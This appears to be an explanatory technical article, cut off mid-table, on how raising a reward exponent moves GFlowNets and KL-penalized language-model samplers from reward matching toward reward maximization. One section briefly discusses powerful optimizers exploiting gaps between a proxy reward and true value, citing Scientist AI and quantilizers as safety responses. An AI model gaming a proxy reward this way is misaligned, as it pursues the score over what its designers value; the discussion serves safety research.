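# Temperature sharpening and the drift of reward-proportional samplers toward reward maximization

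## Sampling in proportion to reward, and the exponent that sharpens it

Many AI systems propose outputs, such as molecules, sentences, plans or scientific hypotheses, and score each one with a *reward*, a number meant to rise with the output's quality. A *maximizer* searches for the output with the highest reward and returns it (the mathematical name for this operation is argmax). A *reward-proportional sampler* instead draws an output at random, giving each a probability proportional to its reward, so it returns good outputs often, middling ones sometimes and poor ones occasionally.

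A continuous range lies between these two, and an *exponent*, β, sets the position on it. The system raises every reward to the power β before sampling, so a higher β favours high-reward outputs more strongly. The *temperature* is 1/β. The term comes from physics, where a hot system moves among many states and a cold one settles into the state of lowest energy. Raising the exponent is therefore the same as lowering the temperature, and both are also called sharpening the distribution.

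Suppose three options have rewards of 10, 9 and 5. At β = 2 the squared rewards are 100, 81 and 25, which sum to 206, so the sampler picks the first option with probability 100/206.

| Option | Reward | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 41.7% | 48.5% | 74.1% | 100% |
| B | 9 | 37.5% | 39.3% | 25.8% | 0% |
| C | 5 | 20.8% | 12.1% | 0.07% | 0% |

The odds between any two options equal the ratio of their rewards, raised to the power β. A is twice as likely as C at β = 1, four times as likely at β = 2 and 1,024 times as likely at β = 10. B's reward is nearly as high as A's, so at the same exponents A is only 1.1, 1.2 and 2.9 times as likely as B. An exponent can therefore make a poor option very rare while the sampler still often picks one that is nearly as good as the best. At β = 100, B still appears about once in 38,000 draws. The sampler becomes a maximizer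 only in the limit as β goes to infinity.

### One formula for two fields

The table treats the three options as equally available at the outset. Most real systems start from something less even, such as a pretrained language model that already finds some sentences far more likely than others. This starting point is the *base distribution*, p₀. Multiplying it by the sharpened reward and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives the *tilted distribution*:

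p(x) = p₀(x) · R(x)^β / Z

Here x is an output, R(x) is its reward and Z is the sum used for rescaling. The base probabilities matter a good deal at moderate exponents. If they are 1, 9 and 90 percent for A, B and C, then at β = 1 the mediocre option C still makes up 83 percent of the draws. At β = 10 C makes up only 2 percent, but B is drawn more often than A, at 74 percent compared with 24. A becomes the most common draw at higher exponents, since a large enough exponent can offset any low base probability that is above zero.

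The same distribution often appears in a different form, because a power of a positive number is also an exponential of its logarithm:

R^β = exp(β log R)

The two sides of the identity are used in different fields. *SkillFlow* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, uses the identity to show that sampling in proportion to R^β is the best policy for a learner whose reward is log R plus a bonus for randomness weighted by 1/β.

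Developers of language models arrive at the formula by way of a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it. Pushing the score up with no restraint has a predictable end. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the optimum is a model that produces only the single best-scoring text, or only the texts that tie for best. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to subtract a cost for moving away from the base model. The measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(x)/p₀(x)) over outputs x drawn from the adjusted model π, and the developer multiplies it by a coefficient λ. Writing r(x) for the reward model's score,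 the quantity to maximize is

average of r(x) under π − λ · KL(π ‖ p₀)

and a rearrangement turns this into

λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ p\*), where p\*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best possible π is p\*. If the score is a log-reward, r = log R, and β = 1/λ, then p\* is the tilted distribution again, and a weaker penalty means a higher exponent. As λ approaches zero, the output concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those with nonzero probability under the base model, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

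It is easy to make mistakes when converting between the two forms, because language-model developers usually use the reward model's raw score as r, without taking a logarithm. If 10, 9 and 5 were raw scores and λ were 1, A would be about 148 times as likely as C, not twice as likely. Multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't change the probabilities in the power form, because the constant cancels, but doubling every score in the exponential form has the same effect as halving λ. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

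Below, β is always the exponent and λ is the penalty coefficient. Korbak and colleagues, like many others, use β for the penalty coefficient, so their β falls when the exponent rises.

The common formula has practical consequences. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, proved that a method for fine-tuning generative models, developed from work on reward-proportional sampling, has the same training loss as an older KL-penalized method, up to a constant factor. They also re-examined a test with 25 clusters of points on which KL-penalized learning had seemed to miss part of the target. The reward function had defined the wrong target, and once it was corrected, a simple KL-penalized method recovered the clusters. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, give one family of losses for both molecule generators and language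 models. They report that a version of one of these losses was used to train the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models.

### Token temperature is a different setting

The "temperature" setting that makes a chatbot's replies more or less varied is *token temperature*, which is different from reward temperature. A chatbot writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The setting raises those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, without using any reward. Reward temperature acts on whole outputs through a separate score, and in a language model the developer fixes it during training. A model trained with a very small λ already concentrates on high-reward text at T = 1, the setting that leaves its probabilities unchanged.

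Sharpening the distribution over each token can give a different result from sharpening the distribution over complete replies. Suppose a model starts with "Perhaps" 60 percent of the time and then has ten equally likely ways to continue, and starts with "No" 40 percent of the time and then stops. The most likely complete reply is "No", at 40 percent, while each of the others has a 6 percent chance. But at a token temperature of zero, the model always picks "Perhaps" because it is the more likely first word, so it never produces "No".

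Some systems have both settings. In *Trajectory balance*, Malkin, Jain and colleagues describe training samplers with a higher temperature on the individual steps, so that they explore more widely, without changing the reward that defines the final target.

### GFlowNets

The samplers in that work are *GFlowNets*, short for generative flow networks, and much of the research on exponents concerns them. A GFlowNet is a neural network that builds an object step by step, such as a molecule from fragments, and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. The definition has changed little since then, and *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) still gives the aim as sampling x with probability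 R(x)/Z.

Malkin and colleagues compare the method to water flowing through pipes. Water enters at the empty object, divides at every choice of next step, and drains out at the finished objects, with the amount leaving at each one equal to its reward. At every partly built object, the inflow must equal the outflow. The network learns to estimate the flow through each pipe, and the sampler chooses each step with probability proportional to the flow along it. If the flows balance everywhere, the sampler produces each finished object with probability equal to its reward divided by the total flow, which is the sum of all rewards.

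The balancing is needed because one molecule can usually be assembled in several orders. A simpler scheme that treats each order as a separate result would produce a molecule with probability proportional to its reward times the number of ways to build it. Large molecules can be assembled in many more orders than small ones, so small molecules would rarely be sampled. Text written from left to right doesn't have this problem, because a given sentence can be written in only one order.

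A GFlowNet's flows measure the total reward in a given direction, not the largest single reward there. *QGFN* (2024), a paper on making GFlowNets greedier, illustrates this with two doors. The left door leads to 100 doors, each hiding a reward of 1, and the right door leads to a single reward of 100. Both sides have the same total, so a GFlowNet goes left half the time, whereas a reward maximizer always goes right. Squaring the rewards changes the totals to 100 on the left and 10,000 on the right, so the GFlowNet goes right about 99 times in 100.

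Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues wanted the less greedy behaviour for drug discovery. The reward there might come from a docking simulation, which estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. The simulation is a cheap stand-in for a laboratory assay, which is itself a cheap stand-in for a clinical trial. Laboratories also test candidates in large batches. If a batch contains only close relatives that one simulation rates highly, they may all fail together if the simulation is wrong about that family, so Bengio and colleagues wanted candidates from all the regions where the score is high.

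In the main molecule experiment, the reward was a neural network's prediction of the docking score, rescaled so that most values fell between 0 and 10. Similarity between molecules was measured on a scale where 1 means the same structural features. The thousand best molecules from the GFlowNet had an average pairwise similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.62 for a standard reward-maximizing algorithm and 0.59 for a sampler that makes small random changes. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 distinct molecular scaffolds scoring above 8, while the random-change sampler found fewer than 100.

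The original 2021 paper describes raising the reward to a power, β, as the way to control how selective the generator is. It includes a check in which training at β = 4 shifted the output towards higher scores, as expected. The settings listed for the molecule experiments have β = 10, which makes a molecule scoring 8 about 110 times as likely as one scoring 5. The diversity that attracted other researchers to GFlowNets therefore seems to have come from a sampler that was already well sharpened.

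### From diverse molecules to safer systems

In the drug example, the docking score is a *proxy reward*, the number the system receives. The *true value* is whether the molecule helps patients, which is what the designers care about and the score only approximates. This distinction matters well outside chemistry.

In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Yoshua Bengio (2023) argued that a powerful optimizer will seek out the places where an estimated reward exceeds the true one, and that a safer system would consider many possible theories instead of relying on one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, included this argument in their case for Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals that weighs all plausible theories. They compared its advantage to that of reward matching, which looks for every way to score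 well, over reward maximization, which can settle on any one of them.

Another compromise, besides proportional sampling, is a *quantilizer*, which samples from the base distribution restricted to its top fraction q by reward. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base. This cap on the *density ratio*, the factor by which an output's probability has grown, makes a quantilizer's worst-case harm easy to bound. With the uneven base used earlier and q set at 10 percent, a quantilizer would return A 10 percent of the time and B 90 percent, each at ten times its base probability, whereas tilting at β = 10 made A about 24 times as likely.

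Matching and maximizing are the two ends of a range, and systems in use sit somewhere between them. Even the formal safety argument for Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) concerns a predictor trained towards the unsharpened probabilities, where β = 1. Arithmetic can partly determine how much protection remains at β = 10 or β = 100, but who sets the exponent, and whether competition between developers raises it, depends on people and institutions.

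## What raising the exponent does to the distribution

The rule for the odds between two outputs needs one more factor when the base distribution is uneven:

p(1)/p(2) = [p₀(1)/p₀(2)] · (R₁/R₂)^β

The base odds stay fixed, and each unit added to β multiplies the odds by R₁/R₂. The formula includes only the two outputs being compared, so removing option C from the earlier example would not change the odds of A over B. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves a converse for a choice among three or more options. If the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their scores (here, their log-rewards), and better options always get more probability, then the probabilities must take this exponential form for some β, which the proof doesn't determine.

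### The limit, and what happens to ties

Let x\* be an output with the highest reward and x any output that scores lower. A probability can't exceed 1, so the odds formula gives

p(x) ≤ [p₀(x)/p₀(x\*)] · (R(x)/R(x\*))^β

The last ratio is below 1, so the bound shrinks to zero as β grows. Azimzadeh uses this argument in *Softmax sensitivity to temperature* to show that all the probability ends up on the top-scoring outputs. If several outputs tie for the top, the reward ratio between them is 1 at every exponent, so they keep their proportions from the base distribution. A uniform base gives an even split.

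Ties in reward are normal when a checker marks each answer right or wrong. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five outputs whose base probabilities are 10, 22, 18, 25 and 25 percent, where only the first three are correct. As the exponent grows, the probabilities of those three approach 20, 44 and 36 percent. A model that always produced the first output would earn the same perfect score, so reward alone does not favor the spread. The limiting distribution therefore maximizes reward while keeping the base model's relative probabilities among the best outputs.

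A trained network may not reach this limit. Dymetman optimized a tiny model of three-token sequences in which a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The model's last token depended only on the middle one, so it could not represent the exact limit, which covers nine correct sequences. At an exponent of 5 it put 97 percent of its probability on three of them, and at 10 it put 97 percent on a single one. The model could have come much closer to the exact limit, but at high exponents the training objective weights correctness so heavily that resemblance to the base model has little effect. Dymetman expects large language models to behave similarly, but offers this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. The calculations below describe the exact tilted distribution.

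### How fast the average reward rises

Write m for the average log-reward under the tilted distribution. When β rises slightly, each output's probability changes at the rate

dp(x)/dβ = p(x) · (log R(x) − m)

As β increases, outputs with log-reward above the average, m, gain share, and those below it lose share. Because m also rises, an output can gain at first and lose later. Option B does this in the earlier table. Its share peaks near β = 2.5, where m overtakes B's log-reward.

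Multiplying both sides by log R(x) and summing over all outputs gives the speed at which the average itself moves:

dm/dβ = average of (log R)² − m² = variance of log R

A variance is never negative, so the average log-reward never falls as the exponent rises. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, reaches the same conclusion from the convexity of log Z, whose slope in β is m. Pitis proves that the expected total reward of agents that act over many steps also never falls as β rises.

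The identity also explains why the gains eventually run out. For A, B and C, the variance falls from 0.070 at β = 1 to 0.047 at β = 2 and 0.0024 at β = 10. Raising β from 1 to 2 lifts the typical reward (the geometric mean) from 8.3 to 8.8. Raising it to 10 lifts the typical reward to 9.7, and any further increase can add at most another 0.3. The variance falls more slowly on a continuous scale with a smooth, rounded peak. For that case, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a variance proportional to 1/β², so doubling the exponent cuts the rate of improvement to a quarter.

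As β rises, each further gain in the average log-reward m also moves the distribution further from the base. The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the base equals β·m − log Z. Differentiating this with respect to β shows that the divergence grows at β times the variance of the log-reward, while m grows at the variance itself. A small gain in m therefore adds β times as much KL divergence, so the same gain adds ten times as much at β = 10 as at β = 1. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that tilted distributions achieve the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, so no other way of changing the distribution would produce the same gain with less divergence.

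As the exponent increases, the variance can start near zero, rise to a peak and fall again. This happens when there are a few excellent outputs and a great many decent ones.

### Number against height

Suppose the base distribution is uniform over N outputs with reward r and M outputs with a higher reward R. The total weight of the first group is N·r^β and that of the second is M·R^β. The two are equal at the crossover exponent

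β\* = log(N/M) / log(R/r)

The numerator measures the first group's advantage in number and the denominator the second group's advantage in height. At any exponent, the better group's share of the draws is

1 / (1 + (R/r)^(β\* − β))

If the base is uneven, the total base probability of each group takes the place of N and M.

In the two-door example from *QGFN*, the left door leads to a hundred rewards of 1 and the right door to a single reward of 100. The left door's advantage in number and the right door's advantage in reward size are both 100 to 1, so β\* is exactly 1. This is why the sampler chose evenly between the doors at β = 1 and almost always went right at β = 2.

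*QGFN* also describes a case closer to drug design, with a million molecules that score 0.9 and a dozen that score 1.0. The lower-scoring molecules outnumber the higher-scoring ones by about 83,000 to 1, but the higher score is only 1.11 times the lower, so β\* is 11.33/0.105, or about 108.

| β | Share of draws that are among the twelve best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 32 | 0.035% |
| 64 | 1.0% |
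| 96 | 23% |
| 108 | 51% |
| 128 | 90% |
| 200 | over 99.9% |

At β = 32, the value the paper's molecule experiments use, one of the twelve would turn up about once in 2,900 draws. Raising the exponent from 1 to 64 would move the average reward only from 0.900 to 0.901, but doubling it again to 128 would replace nearly the whole output with the twelve. A chemist who watched the average reward only up to 64 might therefore conclude that the exponent does very little.

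The change is more abrupt, relative to β\*, when the imbalance in numbers is larger. The better group's share climbs from 10 to 90 percent over a range of exponents of width log 81/log(R/r). As a fraction of β\*, this width is log 81/log(N/M), which is 95 percent for the doors, 39 percent for the molecules and 4 percent if the decent outputs outnumber the excellent ones by 10^50 to 1. Such ratios are possible in practice, since one of the tasks in *QGFN* has about 10^100 possible molecules. General guarantees are weak in spaces that large. Pitis gives a bound that, for a single choice among n options, puts the average score within (log n)/β of the best. With 10^100 options and β = 32, this bound allows the typical reward to be as low as about 1/1,300 of the highest.

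Outputs of intermediate quality make the transition more gradual. If the example also had 10,000 molecules scoring 0.95, they would get the largest share of the draws between β = 85 and β = 131, and at β = 108 the twelve best would get 19 percent instead of about half. A reward with many closely spaced levels can produce a fairly smooth climb. The sudden change requires a gap in the scores, with many outputs below it and few above.

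### The same contest in language models

Some methods sharpen a language model by using its own probabilities as the reward. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sample whole replies in proportion to p₀^α, where p₀ is the model's original probability for the reply. This is the tilted distribution with R = p₀ and β = α − 1. In their worked example, one first token leads to a single completion with a weight of 0.40, and another leads to two completions with weights of 0.25 each. Before sharpening, the second token leads by 0.50 to 0.40. At α = 2 the completion weights are squared, and the first token leads by 0.16 to 0.125. Karan and Du consider this useful for reasoning because it steers the model away from tokens that look promising on average but lead only to weak continuations.

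Sharpening can also worsen results from the common technique of sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the answer that most of them reach. If several moderately likely chains lead to the right answer but the single most likely chain leads to a wrong one, sharpening favours the wrong answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, compared ordinary sampling with sampling at α = 4 before a vote among eight chains. Sharpening lowered scores in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In one setting they examined closely, it increased the total probability of correct chains, but increased the probability of the strongest wrong answer even more.

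Raising the exponent cannot correct an imbalance between outputs with the same reward. Pitis imagines a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The paraphrases together have 91 percent of the probability, and this share stays the same at every β because all eleven rewards are equal. If the eleventh reply had a reward 10 percent higher than the others, it would make up half of the draws at about β = 24.

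### Why a value of β means little by itself

The crossover exponent depends on the ratio of the rewards, which can change when someone rescales the score. Subtracting 0.8 from every molecule's score in the example would turn 0.9 and 1.0 into 0.1 and 0.2. The ranking and the gap would stay the same, but β\* would fall from 108 to 16. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right temperature is meaningless until the scale of the reward is fixed.

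Comparing exponents across tasks is just as unreliable. *QGFN* uses β = 32 for molecules and β = 3 for bit strings. In the bit task, every reward lies between 1 and e (about 2.7), so at β = 3 the best string is at most about 20 times as likely as the worst. At β = 32, a molecule scoring 1.0 is about 4 billion times as likely as one scoring 0.5.

The effect of a given exponent also depends on the base distribution. Dymetman takes the checker's 1 or 0 as the log-reward and calculates the exponent needed for 90 percent of answers to be correct. It is 4.4 if the base model is right 10 percent of the time, 2.2 if it is right half the time, and zero if it is already right 90 percent of the time. Dymetman writes that the exponent "has no transparent meaning" and proposes that developers choose the share of correct answers they want and calculate the exponent from that.

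Even within one system, a fixed exponent can act mildly on one question and severely on another. Yang and colleagues call this "dose mismatch". For small β, the KL divergence from the base is approximately

(β²/2) · variance of log R under the base

so a question whose log-rewards are spread twice as widely moves four times as far. With larger exponents, the output can nearly collapse on one question and barely change on the next.

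One remedy is to fix the distance and let the exponent vary. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes a method for training control policies that continually adjusts λ to keep the KL divergence within a chosen limit. Its average success rate across 50 simulated tasks was 68 percent, compared with 35 percent for an earlier method that keeps λ constant.

### Simulated annealing

Optimization researchers used the zero-temperature limit decades before GFlowNets. In *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983) applied a method that physicists used to simulate matter at a given temperature to problems such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route. Each candidate solution has an energy U, such as the route's length. At a fixed temperature T, the method eventually samples candidates with probability proportional to exp(−U/T), which is R^β if U =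 −log R and T = 1/β. *Simulated Annealing Type Algorithms for Multivariate Optimization* notes that the distribution concentrates on the lowest-energy candidates as T approaches zero. Annealing is meant to end at the maximizer of R, and the randomness at higher temperatures is meant to help the search reach it.

The search moves by small changes, so it can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. If escaping means climbing by an energy d, each attempt succeeds with probability about exp(−d/T), which becomes tiny as T falls. The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) explains that the search is guaranteed to find the best solution only if these probabilities add up to infinity over an endless run. A temperature of d/log t after t steps just satisfies this condition. The exponent can then grow only as fast as log t, so doubling the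 exponent requires squaring the number of steps.

Sampling from a sharpened distribution is also difficult in language models. Methods for drawing whole replies in proportion to p₀^α are approximate, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that they do not sample that distribution accurately under realistic computing budgets. A developer who sets α = 4 may therefore get replies from a distribution noticeably different from the one proportional to p₀^4.

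## Why practitioners raise the exponent

Researchers who train reward-proportional samplers raise β almost routinely, even though a high exponent makes the target distribution hard to sample from accurately. *QGFN* describes typical values as far above 1. At β = 1, these samplers tend to return too few of the outputs their designers want, and raising β is the simplest way to fix this.

### A reward that barely separates good from bad

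An early case came from compiler design. A program consists of many operations, some of which need the results of others, and the compiler decides which processor runs each operation and in what order. Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, trained a GFlowNet to propose schedules for four identical processors. They scored each schedule by its speedup, the time the program would need on one processor divided by the time it needs on all four, so the score can't exceed 4. When they used the speedup itself as the reward, finding a fast schedule took too many samples to be practical.

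The odds formula helps explain this. At β = 1, a schedule with a speedup of 3.2 is only twice as likely as one with a speedup of 1.6, and there can be many more slow schedules than fast ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore used

log R = (speedup − m)/σ

where m is the number of processors and σ is a temperature. The constant m cancels, so this amounts to raising e^speedup to the power β = 1/σ. They trained one network on temperatures from 1 down to 0.01 and then sampled at 0.005, where β is 200. If the network matches its target exactly, a schedule with a speedup of 3.2 is then about 485 million times as likely as one with a speedup of 3.1.

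Even with a raised exponent, the GFlowNet still produced varied schedules. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 schedules from it and 1,000 from PPO, a standard reward-maximizing algorithm. They kept the 100 from each with the best estimated speedups and tested those on simulated hardware that violated the estimate's assumptions. On a program of about 78 operations, PPO had the better estimated speedup, 3.28 against 3.21. When data moved slowly between processors, the GFlowNet's best candidate reached 1.78 and PPO's reached 1.38. When each transfer started with a long delay, they reached 2.11 and 1.87. The two were nearly equal when only the estimates of the operations' running times were wrong. The GFlowNet's candidates also differed more from one another on all three measures of variety.

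Even at β = 200, a sampler can stay diverse if many outputs have equal or nearly equal rewards. For example, swapping the labels of the four identical processors gives up to 24 schedules with the same speedup. But the good results on the altered hardware also depended on testing 100 candidates there and keeping the fastest, a safeguard that a single draw would lack.

### When mediocre outputs outnumber good ones

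*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for disappointing results at low exponents. Suppose a sampler builds a sequence one symbol at a time and has just reached the best possible sequence. It can stop there or add another symbol. In an exact GFlowNet, the probability of stopping is the reward for this sequence divided by the total reward of all sequences that begin with it, including itself. With B possible symbols and room for k more, at least B^k longer sequences share that beginning. Most of them probably have rewards well above zero, so the chance of stopping falls exponentially as k grows.

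Proteins use 20 amino acids, so a sequence with room for five more has 3.2 million full-length continuations. If that sequence were the best and each continuation had half its reward, the sampler would stop there only about once in 1.6 million visits. The crossover exponent, at which the best sequence is as likely as all those continuations combined, would be about 21.6, and each further position would add about 4.3. One of the paper's experiments allows peptides of 14 to 60 amino acids. If the best peptide had 14, the crossover exponent would be about 199 on the same assumption.

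Jiralerspong and colleagues drew a million random objects for each of several tasks and found that almost all had non-negligible reward. This is partly because they define the reward as the exponential of a score, and in the biological tasks they standardize the score so that one unit is one standard deviation. An average sequence in the validation data then has a reward of 1, and one that is a standard deviation better has a reward of only 2.7. A higher exponent partly makes up for this weak separation between sequences.

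*Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (Chen, Drapeau and colleagues, 2026) shows how much sharpening can help. In one of its tasks, the sampler picks 80 items from a list of 100, and each item multiplies the reward by a fixed factor. The paper counts the distinct sets found with a reward above 700,000. With one established training method, the sampler found an average of 0.8 such sets at β = 0.5, 248 at β = 1 and 12,932 at β = 2, so doubling the exponent from 1 to 2 multiplied the count by about 52.

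### Learning from rankings alone

Choosing β by trial and error is a nuisance, and several groups have looked for other ways to favour high rewards. Chen and Mauch (2023), in *Order-Preserving GFlowNets*, point out that even a perfectly trained sampler often draws outputs far from the best when β is small, but that a large β gives the network little guidance early in training, because almost every output it sees then has a negligible reward.

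Their method discards the size of the reward and keeps only the order. The network learns its own reward, R̂, from pairs of outputs. For each pair it computes R̂(x)/(R̂(x) + R̂(x′)), and training pushes this towards 1 if x is the better output and towards one half if the two tie. Chen and Mauch prove that when n + 1 outputs all differ in quality and R̂ must lie between 1/γ and 1, the best solution is

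R̂(xᵢ) = γ^(i/n − 1)

where i runs from 0 for the worst output to n for the best. Each step up the ranking multiplies the learned reward by the same factor. The range isn't fixed in practice, and training drives γ towards infinity. Squaring γ squares every learned reward, so log γ acts as an exponent that rises by itself. The sampler explores at first and later concentrates on the best outputs.

Chen and Mauch's method removes the need to choose β, and its result does not depend on the scale of the reward. In their grid-navigation test, adding a constant to every reward makes an ordinary GFlowNet explore more and exploit less, even though the ranking of the rewards is unchanged. They also applied the method to molecule design and neural architecture search, and report state-of-the-art results.

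The drawback is that the sampler ignores how close two outputs' rewards are. In the earlier example, options A, B and C had rewards of 10, 9 and 5. With γ = 100, the learned rewards become 1, 0.1 and 0.01, so A gets 90 percent of the draws, B 9 percent and C about 1 percent. B is nearly as good as A but is drawn only a tenth as often, the same ratio as between C and B. Exact ties still share the probability evenly, but near-ties no longer get the similar probabilities that a moderate exponent would give them.

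### Greediness as a dial on a trained sampler

*QGFN* (2024) adds a second network to the GFlowNet. Where the flows measure total reward, the second network estimates Q, the reward that a finished object will have on average if construction continues in a given direction. A number p between 0 and 1 controls how much Q affects each step, and the paper tests three rules for applying it:

- *p-greedy*: with probability p, take the step with the highest Q, and otherwise follow the GFlowNet.
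- *p-quantile*: rank the available steps by Q, discard the bottom fraction p, and let the GFlowNet choose among the rest.
- *p-of-max*: discard every step whose Q is less than p times the highest Q available.

The main test was to assemble molecules from up to nine fragments, with a reward based on predicted binding to a protein called sEH. The researchers drew 1,000 molecules from each trained sampler and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. Lower similarity means more varied molecules.

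| Sampler | Mean reward | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GFlowNet | 0.780 | 0.545 |
| Standard GFlowNet, alternative training loss | 0.716 | 0.513 |
| Network trained for many exponents, used at β = 78 | 0.717 | 0.689 |
| p-greedy | 0.950 | 0.551 |
| p-quantile | 0.955 | 0.509 |
| p-of-max | 0.969 | 0.514 |

The standard GFlowNets and the three new samplers all trained with β = 32. At that exponent, a molecule scoring 0.95 is about 550 times as likely under the target distribution as one scoring 0.78, yet the standard sampler still averaged 0.78. Either the mediocre molecules outnumber the good ones by much more than 550 to 1, or the network had not learned its target well. The result at β = 78 suggests that training was at least part of the problem. The average reward of an exact tilted distribution can't fall as β rises, but the sampler at β = 78 did worse than the standard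 one at β = 32 on both reward and variety. However, it was a different network, trained only on exponents up to 64.

The researchers also forced the sampler to follow the most likely of the steps that Q removes, and the resulting molecules had much lower rewards. The GFlowNet had given those steps an average probability of 3.5 percent, compared with 0.26 percent under a uniform choice among the roughly 382 available steps. So it gave high probability to branches that hold plenty of reward in total but seldom lead to a very good molecule.

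The best rule depends on the task. Discarding a fixed fraction of the possible steps worked well for molecules, where hundreds are available and most are harmful, but poorly for RNA sequences, where the sampler has only five options each time and may need all of them.

A user can change p, or even switch rules, without retraining either network. For the table above, the researchers trained the p-quantile sampler at p = 0.8 and then used it at 0.93, discarding 93 percent of the possible steps. A trained Q can also make an existing sampler greedier. When the researchers added one to a separately trained standard GFlowNet, its mean reward rose from 0.780 to between 0.935 and 0.953, depending on the rule. The exponent used in training is therefore a poor guide to how greedy such a system is in use.

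These rules also carry different risks from those of a higher exponent. For a single choice among A, B and C at β = 1, the p-greedy rule with p = 0.4 picks A 65 percent of the time and C 12.5 percent. An exponent of about 6.1 also brings A to 65 percent, but reduces C to 1 percent. The p-greedy sampler acts as a maximizer part of the time but still produces many poor outputs. The p-quantile rule resembles a quantilizer but lacks its cap on the density ratio, because it keeps a fraction of the available steps, however improbable they were, and repeats the cut throughout construction.

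### Averaging instead of adding

Jiralerspong and colleagues changed how the sampler calculates a branch's value. In their method, trajectory general mellowmax, raising a setting q from 0 to 1 shifts this value from the sum of the rewards beyond each choice, as in a GFlowNet, to their average.

In the earlier two-door example, the rewards behind each door have the same sum, but they average 1 on the left and 100 on the right. A sampler that values each door by a plain average goes right about 99 times in 100, the same result as squaring the rewards. Averaging in effect changes the base distribution, raising the right-hand reward's base probability from 1 in 101 to 1 in 2 because it is behind one of two doors. In their experiments, the researchers also gave better branches extra weight in the average, which concentrates the output further.

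The first test of the new method used all 65,536 DNA sequences of length eight, with laboratory measurements of how strongly each binds to a human protein. The space is small enough to calculate the samplers' ideal distributions exactly, so training errors don't affect the comparison. At β = 4, the GFlowNet put most of its probability on sequences only slightly better than average, while the new method favored sequences scoring above 0.8, which held most of its probability. The GFlowNet needed β = 16 to match it.

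The researchers then tried larger biological tasks, using neural networks to predict the quality of each sequence. After training on 100,000 generated sequences, each method produced samples at ten temperatures, and the researchers selected 100 high-scoring sequences that differed by roughly a quarter of their length or more. The new method matched or beat the GFlowNet on short stretches of messenger RNA and on antimicrobial peptides. On a fluorescent protein of 237 amino acids, it nearly doubled the average score, though results varied more between runs. The GFlowNet used the best of four exponents from 4 to 256, so raising β alone was not enough to match the new method on this protein. All these scores are predictions, and the researchers did not test the sequences in a laboratory. They justify the method with a theorem that links it to robustness against errors in the reward.

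### Greedier training with the same final target

A GFlowNet trains by balancing the flow forward along each step against the flow backward. Chen and colleagues give the two sides unequal weights:

α · F(s) · P_F(s′|s) = (1 − α) · F(s′) · P_B(s|s′)

Here s and s′ are successive stages of an unfinished object, F is the flow through each, and P_F and P_B are the forward and backward probabilities. Setting α = 0.5 gives the ordinary GFlowNet. A higher α adds pressure to lower the probability of each path, most strongly on paths that are already unlikely. This sharpens the sampler during training, while a value below 0.5 makes it explore more.

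If α stays fixed away from 0.5, the output may no longer be proportional to the reward. Chen and colleagues therefore hold α fixed for most of training and move it back towards 0.5 at the end, which restores the original target. In the 80-item task at β = 1, this raised the number of excellent sets from 248 to 2,239. Doubling the exponent under ordinary training produced more, 12,932, and doing both produced 19,088.

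On the sEH molecule task, the number of distinct high-scoring molecules rose with all five training losses tested, from 9 to 25 in the best case and from 38.4 to 40.2 in the weakest. Since the final target is the same, these gains suggest that ordinary training often stops well short of the distribution it aims for. When the method was combined with p-greedy sampling, the average count rose from 436 to 613, but runs varied enough that the two sets of results overlap.

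### Exponents in use

Published experiments vary widely in the exponents they use and the scores they apply them to. To make the settings easier to compare, the last column below gives the odds of sampling a top-scoring item over one that scores 10 percent lower.

| Task | Source | Score | β | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules from fragments | Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues | mostly 0 to 10 | 10 | 2.9 |
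| Molecules from fragments | Chen and colleagues | above 7 counts as excellent | 4 | 1.5 |
| Molecules from fragments | *QGFN* | about 0 to 1 | 32 | 29 |
| Molecules of up to nine atoms | *QGFN* | 0 to 2 | 32 | 29 |
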